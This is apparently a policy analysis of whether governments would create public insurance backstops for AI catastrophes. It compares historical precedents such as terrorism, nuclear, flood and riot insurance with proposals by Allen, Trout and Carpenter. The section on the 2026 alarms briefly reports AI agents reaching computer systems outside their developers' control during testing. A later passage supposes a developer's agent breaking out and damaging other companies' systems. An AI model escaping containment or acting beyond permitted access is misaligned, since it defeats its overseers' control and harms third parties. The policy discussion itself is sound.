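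GAO heard a version of this when it asked whether companies would buy federal pandemic insurance. Some experts thought businesses would not buy it because they expected another round of relief. Congress could restrict relief to businesses that had bought insurance, but GAO noted that this rule might be hard to maintain during a pandemic. A milder remedy is to keep relief much smaller than insurance payments. Federal disaster grants averaged about $5,000 per household, while flood insurance payments averaged about $69,000 in 2017–2021, so flood insurance was still worth having.

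### The September 11 Victim Compensation Fund

The clearest example of ad hoc relief followed the September 11 attacks, which also led to TRIA. On 22 September 2001, President Bush signed a law that gave airlines $5 billion in grants and offered up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. The law capped the airlines' liability for the attacks at the amount of their insurance and created the Victim Compensation Fund for people who were injured and the families of those who were killed. Anyone who applied to the fund gave up the right to sue the airlines.

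Kenneth Feinberg, the lawyer who ran the September 11th Victim Compensation Fund, had no fixed budget. By 2004 the fund had awarded about $7 billion, and the families of the dead had received an average of about $2 million each. About 97 percent of eligible families took part. Congress took almost fourteen months longer to pass the terrorism backstop, which promised money only for future attacks.

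The fund illustrates the Samaritan's dilemma well for two reasons. First, the law required Feinberg to subtract life insurance and pension payments from each award, so a family that had paid for life insurance could receive less from the fund than one that had not. Second, nobody could have counted on the fund in advance, since Congress had created nothing comparable for the families of the 168 people who died in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. People may therefore drop their insurance in the hope of government relief and then not receive any.

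After an AI disaster, a legislature could copy this law closely. It could pay the victims, stop them from suing the developer, and limit the developer's liability to the insurance it held. A developer that expected such treatment would have much less reason to campaign for a backstop, especially one with premiums or safety rules. The expectation would be reasonable if terrorists had misused its model, because the company could present itself as another victim, as the airlines did. It would probably be wrong if the model itself had failed after the company ignored warnings.

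Trout and colleagues point out that a government that promises in advance to cover losses can demand something in return, such as security measures, disclosure or contributions to the cost. The nuclear programme has even earned the government a modest profit. If a government waits and attaches conditions to relief money, they come too late to prevent the disaster. This is a good reason to prefer a backstop, but politicians who will have left office before the disaster may not give it much weight.

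History is a stronger objection to the view that relief will replace a backstop. Congress provided very generous relief in 2001 and then passed a backstop as well. The relief fund paid people for what they had already lost, but it didn't help a builder whose bank wanted proof of terrorism insurance the following spring. Businesses also went on to buy terrorism cover despite the precedent of relief. By 2021, policies that included this cover brought in about 60 percent of the relevant premiums, according to GAO, partly because it was cheap and lenders often required it.

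Relief is therefore most likely to replace a backstop when the main need is to compensate past losses, as it was in 2020, and is a poor substitute when businesses need proof of cover to keep trading. If an AI disaster led to a large compensation fund, but hospitals and banks still could not get the insurance their partners demanded, pressure for a backstop would continue and this argument would have failed. The argument would also be weaker if companies bought a lot of AI catastrophe cover before any disaster, because that would show they were not relying on a rescue. The Geneva Association found that most corporate buyers want AI insurance and would pay extra for it, which suggests some demand for such cover, but its survey asked about generative AI risks in general. Companies may insure against a chatbot's mistakes and still expect the government to deal with a catastrophe.

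## Proposals to prepare an AI backstop in advance

If a government is likely to pay for part of an AI catastrophe anyway, it could settle the terms beforehand. Several authors have published plans for this but disagree about how much Congress should do now. The most demanding plan would require developers to buy a federal indemnity every time they trained a large model, while the most modest would have insurers estimate once a year what a hypothetical disaster would cost them.

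### A backstop to design now and enact later

In his September 2026 paper for CSIS, Gregory Allen proposes that Congress prepare a backstop in stages. The backstop is the third of his four steps, because Congress could not sensibly set its size without knowing how often AI fails and what the failures cost.

The data would come from an incident database at NIST, the federal standards agency. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily, as in the aviation reporting system NASA has run since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report tens of thousands of near misses and similar events to that system each year in return for anonymity and some protection from penalties. Reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in health care and critical infrastructure, which would probably require an act of Congress. State insurance commissioners would combine their records of approved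 exclusions into a national map of what businesses cannot insure. No such map exists, and without one Congress cannot tell which losses a backstop should cover.

The backstop would follow the Price-Anderson Act. Each company would keep part of a loss, the industry as a whole would share the next layer, and the government would pay only above that. Allen wants the statute to define in advance which model failures count, how large the losses must be and which official decides. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 shows the risk of leaving such terms unclear. The drug company Merck and its insurers fought over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses, and they didn't settle until January 2024.

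Allen's last step is to license private organisations to audit AI systems. The paper discloses that Fathom, the nonprofit that developed this idea, funded the research. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that nobody in this arrangement loses money when an audit is wrong, and prefers to make developers buy liability insurance. Allen replies that the Connecticut and Ohio versions bar auditors' staff from owning shares in the companies they audit, and that an insurer relying on an audit would still have its own money at risk. But an insurer has less at risk once the state pays the top layer of losses, so audit quality would matter more with a backstop.

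The plan's main weakness is that an incident database would hold little or no data on catastrophes, the losses a backstop is meant to cover, until one happened. It could show how often chatbots invent refund policies or agents approve false invoices, and near misses might reveal how a larger failure could start. CSIS does not say how much data would be enough, so Congress could delay by asking for more.

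Allen also argues that the backstop would cost nothing if insurers managed without it, because it would never pay. But whether it paid would depend on whether a catastrophe happened, not on how well the private market had developed. If a disaster that would cost the state $50 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening each year, the government's promise is worth $500 million a year to whoever would otherwise bear the loss, even in years when nothing happens. Providing the backstop for free could also discourage private reinsurers from offering the same cover, as Brown and colleagues suspected the terrorism act had done.

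### An industry mutual below the state

Allen took the idea of layers partly from Trout and colleagues, whose July 2026 report gives more attention to the middle layer. They suggest that the leading AI developers form a mutual, a not-for-profit insurer owned by its customers. The developers would in effect insure one another against catastrophes, as the owners of American nuclear plants do through their mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited.

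Members of the mutual would pay for one another's disasters, so each would have a reason to check how carefully the others worked. The mutual could also pay for safety research that benefits every developer but none wants to fund alone. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, Trout and Kvist, 2026) adds that members would review one another's incidents. Lawsuits seldom produce that kind of inquiry, because most end in settlements rather than an expert account of what went wrong.

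Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would contribute expertise and some capital. Catastrophe bonds could add a little more capital. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster occurs. The bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cyber insurance cover, because the issuer must hold the full sum in reserve.

The nuclear comparison is weakest on how many participants can share a loss. The nuclear industry can spread the cost of one accident over roughly a hundred reactors, while three developers account for most of the business market for AI models. If three members shared a $30 billion loss equally, each would owe $10 billion. If the disaster ruined the member that caused it, as it might well do, the other two would owe $15 billion each. Trout and colleagues also describe weaknesses that could affect every developer's models at once, such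 as a technique that defeats all their safeguards. All the members would then be making claims, and only the state would be left to pay them.

Developers may not form a mutual voluntarily, and Trout has argued elsewhere that the law probably needs to require them to insure. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) makes that requirement the first of three tiers. Frontier developers would have to buy private liability insurance. An industry pool would absorb recurring losses short of catastrophe, unlike the mutual, which would exist for disasters. The federal government would reinsure extreme losses.

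*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Henson 2025) also starts from the Price-Anderson Act and proposes a pricing model and public oversight. Henson's examples include risk management tools in health care and autonomous vehicles. When those products fail, they would often injure people one at a time, and insurers can learn to price such losses, as Abraham and Sharkey expect. A public scheme that broad would spend taxpayers' money on risks that have little to do with the shortage of capital for catastrophes.

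None of this is a draft bill. Trout and colleagues describe their layers as a brief survey and leave the full design to a later paper. For now they ask governments to require reports of severe incidents and to commission catastrophe scenarios. They also have interests at stake. Three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could sell AI insurance more safely if the state took the worst losses. Others work for insurers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Fathom, though according to the report not every author endorses every claim. The report and Allen's proposal are not independent arguments for a backstop, because Fathom had a part in both and Allen relies on the report.

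### Charging developers for the state's promise

While still an independent researcher, Trout had proposed a more radical scheme in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024). Congress would require any developer training a model with more than a set amount of computing power to buy an indemnity from the government. The fee for each training run would depend on how dangerous experts thought the model was. Nuclear operators, by contrast, had paid fees based only on a plant's maximum power output, which gave them no reason to run the plant more carefully.

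A government agency would estimate the damage from various disasters, and a yearly survey of experts, including the developers themselves, would estimate the probabilities. Developers know the most about their models but would pay less if everyone thought them safe. Trout's remedy is a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents give their own answer and also predict how other people will answer. The main part of the payment for answer *k* depends on

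log (actual share giving answer *k* / predicted share giving answer *k*)

Suppose 30 percent of respondents say that a disaster has at least a 1 percent chance of happening, but respondents had predicted that only 15 percent would say so. Each respondent who gave that answer scores log(0.30/0.15), or about 0.69. The other 70 percent, whose answer was less common than the predicted 85 percent, each score log(0.70/0.85), or about −0.19. The method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes the risk is high will expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and so expects to gain by giving it.

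This works only if respondents expect most of the others to be honest. Trout would therefore make sure that independent experts far outnumbered developers, ignore a developer's own answers when setting its fee, and fine anyone who colluded.

The fees would help pay for safety research through a formula that favours projects with many backers. If contributors give amounts *c*ᵢ, the project receives (Σ√*c*ᵢ)² in total. If four developers gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, of which the government would add $12 million. If one developer gave $4 million, the government would add nothing, because (√4)² is 4.

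Trout acknowledges that both mechanisms need more testing. A harder problem is that the survey can elicit honest answers that are still wrong. The specialists whom Brookhaven consulted in 1957 had no obvious reason to lie, but their estimates of the likelihood of a severe reactor accident differed by a factor of 10,000. A fee based on such answers would be an honest guess that developers would dispute and Congress would have to defend.

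### A yearly exercise in estimating invented losses

In August, Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) proposed a much smaller first step, in which the government would ask insurers each year what a specific hypothetical AI catastrophe would cost. The US Treasury already does this for terrorism through a "data call".

The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office first ran the data call in 2016 and made it compulsory in 2017. The 2024 scenario described a car bomb that scattered radioactive caesium over Atlanta, and specified the day, time, street corner, wind speed and weight of explosive. In the 2026 scenario, a hijacked cargo plane crashed into data centres in Ashburn, Virginia, while malware disabled a large cloud provider. Insurers calculated what they would owe under their existing policies, and how much of that they, their reinsurers and the government would each pay. ISO, which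 wrote the standard AI exclusions, collected the answers and gave the Treasury figures that did not identify individual insurers.

The Federal Insurance Office published the results by type of insurer. Added together, they show who would pay for the Ashburn attack.

| Payer | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Insurers, within their deductibles | 5.0 |
| Reinsurers, within those deductibles | 3.5 |
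| Federal government | 4.8 |
| Insurers, sharing losses above their deductibles | 0.6 |
| Reinsurers, sharing losses above the deductibles | 0.6 |
| Total (figures do not sum exactly because of rounding) | 14.6 |

Almost $13 billion of this came from the cyberattack, not the crash. The Treasury expects it would recover its whole share through surcharges on commercial policies.

Carpenter and colleagues put the response rate at 90 percent or more. For 2026, the Federal Insurance Office reports that, measured by premiums, at least 99.7 percent of the larger domestic insurers responded, but the figure for small ones could be as low as 74.1 percent. According to the U.S. Treasury's *2026 Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Data Call* (2026), insurers with less than $10 million of relevant premiums need not take part, and small insurers above that level skip the scenario. The government spends $4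 million to $7 million a year running the whole terrorism programme, not counting the time insurers spend on their answers.

An AI version would address part of the problem with Allen's database, because it would not have to wait for a catastrophe. The theory behind it comes from Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has thought of yet. Insurers normally price only events like those that have already happened. By writing scenarios and estimating their costs again and again, people would gradually move more events out of the unimagined group. The total loss by time *t* is

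*X*(*t*) = *Z*₁ + *Z*₂ + … + *Z*ₙ₍ₜ₎

where *N*(*t*) is the number of catastrophes by then and each *Z* is the cost of one. (The Open Philanthropy Action Fund, part of a group that has funded much work on AI risk, supported Carpenter's research.)

The terrorism data call estimates a single loss, *Z*, but not the likelihood of the attack, which strongly affects the price of a backstop. An event costing $14.6 billion has an average annual cost of $730 million if it happens once in 20 years, but $14.6 million if it happens once in 1,000. The exercise would be more useful for choosing where a backstop should start and estimating how much it might have to pay than for deciding what to charge for it.

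*Dark Speculation* goes further and proposes that underwriters also estimate probabilities, separately from the people who write the scenarios. In both works, Carpenter and co-authors expect underwriters to scale exaggerated fears down to realistic ones. The separation matters because detail can make a scenario seem more likely than it is. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1983 that people often judge a detailed story more probable than a more general one that includes it.

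Two features of the terrorism exercise would work badly for AI. In every year but one, the Treasury has left out liability claims because they were too difficult to project, and liability could be the largest part of an AI loss. Insurers also count only what their policies would pay, so their estimates would fall as they added AI exclusions, even if the expected harm did not. An AI exercise would therefore need to cover total damage as well. But asking hundreds of insurers whether they would pay for a particular AI failure could reveal a lot about silent cover.

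Carpenter and colleagues concede that an AI catastrophe could be global, or set off other catastrophes, in ways that a single scenario would miss, but they argue that many of its components are familiar. For example, an attack with a biological weapon would cause much the same kinds of damage whether or not AI had helped to design it. This argument is convincing for misuse by terrorists or criminals, but less so for failures that arise when many AI agents interact, which insurers have never had to estimate in any form.

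### Do the reasons for acting early hold up?

Although the proposals ask for different things, most of the case for acting early rests on four premises:

1. An AI catastrophe too large for private insurers is possible.
2. The government would pay for much of it whether or not it had promised to.
3. A promise made beforehand can be exchanged for something, such as fees or security measures.
4. A law written in a hurry after the loss would be worse.

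Few people would deny that an AI catastrophe is possible. In April 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in leading banks to discuss the risks from Claude Mythos Preview. But Congress rarely acts on possibility alone, and it did not create a pandemic backstop even after a pandemic. A backstop is also useful only for losses that are too large for insurers but small enough for a government to pay. Trout notes that a state, like a company, could not compensate people for an existential disaster.

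The record of 2001 and 2020 supports the premise that the government would pay even without a backstop arranged in advance. But the proposals also depend on the government paying developers' legal bills, and voters' sympathy for victims does not commit it to that. If developers already benefit from an unspoken promise of rescue, the government has good reason to charge them for it but little reason to expand it.

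The best evidence that a government can get something in exchange for a backstop is that the Atomic Energy Commission accepted safety conditions in return for the nuclear indemnity. AI developers have less reason to make such a deal, since they already release models without full insurance and can lose no more than their assets. This is probably why Trout's 2024 scheme is compulsory. But if legislators are willing to compel developers, they can demand safety measures without offering public money. Illinois did so in July 2026, when it required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Only the government can supply summary scores from classified tests of how much a model would help someone build weapons, and Trout and colleagues suggest that it could give these to insurers.

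The evidence that hurried laws are worse is mixed. Congress spent three years on the nuclear indemnity, but its $500 million ceiling was still just the midpoint between zero and $1 billion. Congress passed the terrorism act after a disaster and set it to expire after three years. It has renewed the act four times, and the Federal Insurance Office finds that changes at those renewals, together with growing premiums, have generally reduced the government's potential share of losses. A rushed law with an expiry date may be easier to correct than a careful law without one. Trout's 2024 scheme includes an expiry date for this reason.

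If Congress acts early, it could also write the law for the wrong technology. ISO's parent company, Verisk, was already considering new exclusions for AI agents in July 2026, six months after its generative AI exclusions took effect. A statute that covered the failure of a single foundation model might exclude a disaster in which thousands of agents interacted badly and no single model was at fault. A broad definition would cover more cases but make lawsuits like Merck's more likely. Congress could instead let an official decide after the event whether the law applies, as the terrorism act does, but insurers would then be less certain whether the government would pay.

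These objections are much weaker against preparing a design or estimating losses than against enacting a full backstop. A government can leave a draft law unused and revise it every year. Having a draft would shorten the work after a disaster, but in 2001 and 2002 Congress had proposals within weeks and spent most of its time on the dispute over lawsuits. A prepared AI bill would therefore save time only if it also settled who could sue whom.

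Legislators have little incentive to do even this much, since voters seldom reward them for harm that never happens. The cyber precedent is discouraging. FDD had hoped the Treasury's June 2026 report would recommend a cyber programme, but the report concluded that catastrophic cyber events needed further evaluation.

The yearly exercise has better prospects because it could start inside an existing programme. Trout and colleagues suggest that the Treasury use an AI-enabled terrorist attack as the scenario for one of its data calls. This would probably need no new law, since the terrorism act already lets the Treasury secretary decide what other information to collect. A scenario without terrorists, such as a faulty model that disrupted hospitals across the country, would probably need new authority from Congress.

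Congress could authorise an AI exercise when it renews the terrorism insurance programme, which expires at the end of 2027. In January 2026 a House committee voted 51 to 2 for a bill to extend the programme to 2034. The exercise would cost a few million dollars a year and would not commit the government to paying for losses, but adding an AI backstop to the bill could endanger a renewal that insurers and property owners badly want.

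## Is a disaster necessary or sufficient?

Precedents support each of the rival forecasts, so a fairer test is to compare cases where a law passed with cases where none did. An event that preceded one law explains little if the same kind of event also happened where no law passed.

In 1968, Congress created reinsurance for riot damage and a flood insurance programme. Florida set up a hurricane fund in 1993, and Australia started a terrorism pool in 2003 after an attack on another country.

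### Riots and floods, 1968

Riots in the Watts district of Los Angeles did about $38 million of damage in August 1965, and riots followed in Detroit, Newark and other cities in the summer of 1967. Insurers had always covered riot damage in ordinary property policies for little or no extra charge, as they did with terrorism before 2001. President Johnson's commission on the riots appointed the President's National Advisory Panel on Insurance in Riot-Affected Areas, which published *Meeting the Insurance Crisis of Our Cities* in January 1968.

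The riots of 1967 cost insurers less than $75 million, about a tenth of what Hurricane Betsy had cost them two years earlier, and the panel had no doubt that insurers could afford larger losses. But insurers could not tell how bad the next riots might be. Executives testified that they could not keep insuring inner-city property unless the government protected them against catastrophic riot losses. One executive also thought British and European reinsurers would probably restrict or withdraw riot cover, although one of the world's largest reinsurers told the panel it would keep offering it, at higher prices and on stricter terms.

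Insurers had avoided these neighbourhoods for years, and some marked them with a red line on their maps. When the panel surveyed poor areas of six cities, more than 40 percent of business owners had serious problems with property insurance. The problems were severe even in St. Louis, which had no riots. The riots gave Congress a reason to act on an old shortage. Under the U.S. Code (1994), any insurer that bought federal riot reinsurance had to help its state run a plan to make property insurance easier to get. A critical history in CalMatters (2025) argues that these plans mostly protected insurers and landlords, and led some landlords to burn down their own buildings for the payout.

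After the Mississippi flood of 1927, private insurers concluded that flood insurance "cannot successfully be written", according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *How 20th-Century Events Shaped the National Flood Insurance Program* (2016). Congress passed a flood insurance act in 1956 but refused to fund it. Resources for the Future attributes the refusal to a fear that only the owners of the most exposed property would buy policies, while the National Academies also blame a lack of support from insurers.

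Hurricane Betsy killed more than 80 people in 1965 and was the first American hurricane to cause over $1 billion of damage. Insurers lobbied Congress for three years to create a federal flood insurance programme, according to Scripps News' *Federal Flood Insurance Exists Because Private Insurers Wanted Out*. Legislators also had a reason to want one, because they had voted money for victims of the 1964 Alaska earthquake and then for victims of Betsy. Pew Charitable Trusts list controlling the cost of such relief among the programme's aims. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *National Flood Insurance Act of 1967* (1967) recommended a bill for a joint programme between the government and private insurers.

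Both attempts at flood insurance followed a disaster, and private cover was already missing both times, so neither fact explains why only the second attempt worked. Insurers' support and the rising cost of relief are more likely explanations, but they changed at about the same time and are hard to separate. The cost of relief also complicates the forecast that governments will pay for relief after an AI disaster instead of creating a backstop. They may do that once or twice, but after several expensive relief laws a permanent scheme starts to look cheaper.

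### Florida and Australia

Hurricane Andrew struck Florida in August 1992 and led to $16.5 billion in claims, according to American Banker's *Florida creates hurricane claims fund that could secure debt*. At least nine insurers based in the state went bankrupt. Others announced they would cancel a total of 844,000 policies. In May 1993 the legislature banned such cancellations for 180 days, according to a Florida Senate report, but that only postponed the problem until November.

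Tom Gallagher, the state's insurance commissioner, had proposed a catastrophe fund that spring, but legislators had not been receptive. They passed it in a special session in November, when the ban was about to expire. The fund would repay insurers 75 percent of their hurricane losses above twice their annual premiums. The same week, legislators also barred insurers from cancelling more than 5 percent of their policies statewide.

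Florida's fund is barely a public backstop in the strict sense. Insurers pay for it through premiums and, after a bad storm, emergency charges. The law forbids using state or local government money to secure its debts. In effect, the state organised a way for insurers to borrow against future premiums.

State Farm and Allstate, two of the largest insurers in Florida, said hurricanes were uninsurable. Lawmakers and insurers asked Washington for a national fund but did not get one (PropertyCasualty360, 2007). The same hurricane and cancellations led to a law in Florida but not one from Congress, where the exposed states were outnumbered.

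Australia is the most informative of the four cases because it comes closest to separating a disaster from its effect on insurance. After September 11, insurers and reinsurers gradually stopped covering terrorism worldwide, including in Australia. ARPC, the public corporation that now runs the Australian pool, says this left commercial property uninsured against terrorist attacks and made it harder to finance projects and refinance loans. In May 2002 the government promised to act, according to the Australian Treasury's *Terrorism Insurance Act Review 2012* (2012). The treasurer, Peter Costello, announced the scheme that October, and it began on 1 July 2003. In the press release *Australian Reinsurance Pool Corporation* (2003), Costello described the problem as a "clear market failure".

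The Australian government made its promise five months before the October announcement, when nobody had attacked Australia and Australian insurers had no large domestic terrorism loss to recover from. The Bali bombings, which killed 88 Australians two weeks before the announcement, may have made the scheme easier to pass. The government meant the pool to be temporary. It was still running in 2021 with a guarantee of 10 billion Australian dollars, according to the Australian Treasury's *Terrorism Insurance Act Review 2021* (2021).

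The effects of an AI disaster could spread in the same way. Global reinsurers might exclude AI everywhere after one large loss in the United States, and Australia or Britain would then face a shortage of cover without having had a disaster.

### Twelve cases compared

| Case | Shock | Did insurers withdraw? | Who lobbied | Time to enactment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US terrorism act, 2002 | September 11 attacks | Yes | Insurers, lenders, property owners | 14 months | Federal reinsurance |
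| Pool Re, Britain, 1993 | IRA bomb in the City of London | Yes | Insurers, employers, property owners | 13 months | State support behind an industry pool |
| US riot reinsurance, 1968 | Riots of 1965–67 | Some did, and more threatened to | Insurers | 12 months after the 1967 riots | Federal reinsurance |
| US flood insurance, 1968 | Hurricane Betsy, 1965 | Yes, but decades earlier | Insurers | 35 months | Federal flood programme |
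| Florida hurricane fund, 1993 | Hurricane Andrew, 1992 | Yes, until the state limited cancellations | The state insurance commissioner | 15 months | State fund that insurers pay for |
| Australian terrorism pool, 2003 | Attacks in the United States | Yes | Insurers, banks and property owners joined the talks | 22 months, to the scheme's start | State reinsurance |
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | None | No, but they offered too little | Reactor makers, utilities | 3 years after General Electric's first warning | Federal indemnity and liability cap |
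| Swine flu vaccine, 1976 | A flu scare and a court award | Yes, before any claims | Vaccine makers, insurers | 4 months after an insurer's first refusal | Government took on the claims |
| US space launch law, 1988 | Loss of the shuttle Challenger | No | Rocket makers | 34 months | Promise that depends on a later vote |
| US pandemic bills, 2020–22 | Covid-19 | Yes, but years earlier | Business policyholders, with insurers opposed to the first bill | – | No law |
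| US natural-catastrophe bills, from the 1990s | Hurricane Andrew, Northridge earthquake | Yes, in a few states | Some insurers, members from exposed states | – | No federal law |
| US cyber backstop, since 2022 | No catastrophe so far | Only from the worst risks | No broad campaign | – | Officials still studying it |

These twelve cases suggest that a disaster is neither necessary nor sufficient for a law to pass. A disaster of the kind the scheme would cover had occurred in eight of them, if Australia counts, and six of those eight produced a law. Three of the other four also produced a law, so the success rate is 75 percent with or without a disaster.

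Withdrawal of insurance cover predicts a law slightly better than a disaster does, if the withdrawal is recent. In seven of the twelve cases, insurers or reinsurers had refused cover, or openly threatened to, within roughly the previous two years. A law followed in six of those seven, compared with three of the other five. That difference is too small to mean much by itself.

The difference in speed is clearer. All six laws that followed a recent withdrawal took less than two years, and most took between 12 and 15 months. The nuclear, flood and space launch laws each took nearly three years or more. Annual renewals explain this fairly well, because more people complain as each renewal date passes after a withdrawal. There were no such renewal dates before Price-Anderson, the nuclear law.

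Whether insurers have recently withdrawn also explains the pandemic case better than the disaster does, since they had dropped virus cover long before Covid-19. A disaster seems to matter mainly because it makes insurers withdraw, and other events can do that too, as the vaccine insurers' refusal shows.

Insurers' retreat from AI in 2026 is so far closer to the riot case than to the terrorism cases, because many insurers have secured the right to stop covering AI losses but few customers have been affected yet.

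### Why twelve cases prove less than they seem to

Reclassifying a single case changes the result. The riot panel reported that insurers had not cancelled policies in large numbers, partly because some states had forbidden it, so one could reasonably count the riot case as having no withdrawal. A law would then have followed in five of the six cases with a recent withdrawal, and four of the other six cases would have a law. The measured speeds also depend on the starting date. The riot law's time would be three years instead of 12 months if counted from Watts rather than Detroit.

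The cases are also well known, and successes become well known more easily than failures. An industry that asked for a backstop, got no response and carried on would leave little trace. The failures in the table are there because Congress published bills or GAO wrote reports about them. A list like this can miss cases such as Canada. Canadian insurers faced the same withdrawal of terrorism reinsurance after September 11 as Australian insurers did, but Canada never created a terrorism pool, so the withdrawal of reinsurance is not sufficient either.

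The comparison also leaves out successes, including two that the panel listed among the precedents for its own plan. One was the War Damage Corporation, through which insurers sold more than eight million policies in ninety days in 1942, after Pearl Harbor. The other was a 1962 scheme to reinsure American exporters against foreign governments seizing their property or freezing their money, which Congress adopted to encourage exports rather than in response to a disaster. Adding these two would change the comparison little, but nobody knows what a complete list would look like.

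The twelve cases are also not independent. President Johnson signed the riot and flood programmes into law together, as parts of one housing act. The riot panel cited Price-Anderson, American insurers asked in 2001 for a pool like Britain's, and Maloney based the pandemic bill on the terrorism act. Australia acted while Congress was debating the same problem. A government with a recent model to copy needs less persuading, so the nine laws amount to fewer than nine separate pieces of evidence. Having plenty of models could help supporters of an AI backstop, but because earlier cases influenced later ones, the historical success rate is a poor guide to the odds.

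Finally, withdrawal and lobbying are hard to tell apart. The executives who said they could not continue in inner cities were speaking to a panel that was deciding whether to recommend federal help. Some of them would have stayed anyway. An insurer that hopes for a backstop has an incentive to describe a risk as uninsurable, so withdrawal may partly result from insurers expecting the government to step in.

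### The AI alarms of 2026

Two AI alarms in 2026 are a partial test of what a shock does when insurers have not had to pay for it. The first came in April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit unknown security flaws. The second was a series of incidents in which AI agents reached computer systems outside their developers' control during testing. *Lawmakers Call for New AI Rules After Anthropic Researchers' Safety Warnings* (Rozen, 2026) described these incidents in September.

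According to Carpenter and colleagues, leading developers tightened restrictions on their own models after the first alarm, and officials who usually oppose regulation began to consider requiring approval before a release. CSIS notes that the Trump administration also used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The response to the second was broader. On 9 September California enacted the first state law regulating independent auditors of AI products. OpenAI, some of whose agents had been involved in the incidents, called for mandatory national safety requirements. On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's preferred term for AI. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

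The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". According to *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026), it endorses outside auditors and precautions against cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended actions by models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the companies' terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force.

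On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the task force warned companies that it would not tolerate delayed notification or a failure to take responsibility. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, favoured making developers pay for harm under existing law. Lawyers doubted that existing law was strong enough, and nobody had settled whether the developer or the user would have to pay. In November the task force changed course. To encourage companies to report cyber incidents, it urged agencies to limit penalties for those incidents for at least twelve months.

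That concession was the closest the government came to protecting developers, but it was far from a backstop. It concerned penalties from regulators, so it did not limit what victims could recover or promise anyone public money. The official measures dealt with preventing, reporting and punishing failures. Anthropic's own draft bill, reported in October in *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (Ghaffary, 2026), was a plan for regulating safety and security. *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (Claims Journal, 2026) reported that Democrats, who expected to control Congress from January, were preparing many more AI bills.

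People outside government proposed public schemes that year. Carpenter and colleagues began their argument for a yearly loss exercise by citing the Mythos episode, and CSIS published its plan for a staged backstop in September. So the alarms may have helped specialists get proposals ready, which is one of Kingdon's conditions for a new law, but they created no insurance problem for legislators to solve.

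This fits the pattern in the table only loosely. Neither alarm caused a known insured loss of any size, and insurers had begun filing AI exclusions before either of them. A few months is also too short a test, since even the faster laws usually took more than a year. The alarms do suggest that even widespread fear of AI leads first to demands for control, and that demands for insurance come only after someone loses money or cover.

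### Which AI disasters would lead to a backstop

None of the nine laws protected an industry that had just harmed the public. Terrorists, rioters or storms did the damage in six cases. The reactor and vaccine makers had not yet had a disaster, and the shuttle that broke apart belonged to NASA. In an AI disaster, the company that needed protection might also be the one to blame, and legislators would then have an obvious alternative to insuring it.

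The disaster most likely to produce a backstop is therefore an attack in which criminals or a hostile state use AI against thousands of businesses. Cyber and property insurers would pay part of the loss and expect more attacks, and the public would blame the attackers. Even then, governments might amend an existing terrorism scheme instead of passing an AI law, since that would be quicker. The terrorism act can already cover some cyberattacks, and Britain extended Pool Re in 2018 to physical damage from cyber terrorism, as CSIS points out.

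Insurers' response to a fault in a widely used model is harder to predict. Customers' insurers would pay some claims under silent cover and could then exclude AI, as they excluded terrorism after the attacks of September 2001. But investigators might trace the fault to one model, as they traced two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 to a flight-control system. Regulators grounded that aircraft, prosecutors charged Boeing, and insurers went on covering airlines. Insurers would stop covering AI in general only if they thought the next fault could be in any developer's model and nobody could find it in advance.

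If a developer's own agent broke out and damaged other companies' systems, governments would probably punish the developer, as the October warning suggests. Much of the loss would fall on the developer, which has little insurance, so insurers might not withdraw more widely. Harm that follows from deliberate design might also lead to punishment without a wider withdrawal. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of claims that its products were addictive. Insurers that owe nothing have no reason to ask for help. State attorneys general, however, had opened an investigation into OpenAI by that summer.

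An engineered pandemic would also be different, because most business policies already exclude viruses. Governments would probably combine relief for victims with bans or strict controls on the models involved.

A government may create a backstop even when the industry is blamed for the harm. In the 1980s, families sued over injuries they attributed to the whooping cough vaccine, and manufacturers began to leave the market. Children still needed vaccinating, so Congress created a compensation fund in 1986, financed by a tax on vaccines. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan, which depended on the plant's owner, TEPCO, for Tokyo's electricity, took less than five months to create a public body to help the company compensate victims. Nuclear operators were required to contribute to it. Germany had suffered no accident, but it decided it could do without nuclear power and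 voted that summer to close its reactors. A legislature would face much the same choice after an AI disaster that was a developer's fault. If hospitals, banks and government offices could no longer work without the developer's models, that would be the strongest argument for keeping it solvent.

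## Who would press for an AI backstop, and who would resist it

A legislature deciding whether to rescue an AI developer would hear from the developer, its rivals, insurers, business customers and voters. Many of these groups took positions in 2025 and 2026 that suggest what they would say. OpenAI, for example, supported an Illinois bill that would have protected developers from catastrophic losses without public money, by stopping victims from suing them.

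### The liability shield in Illinois

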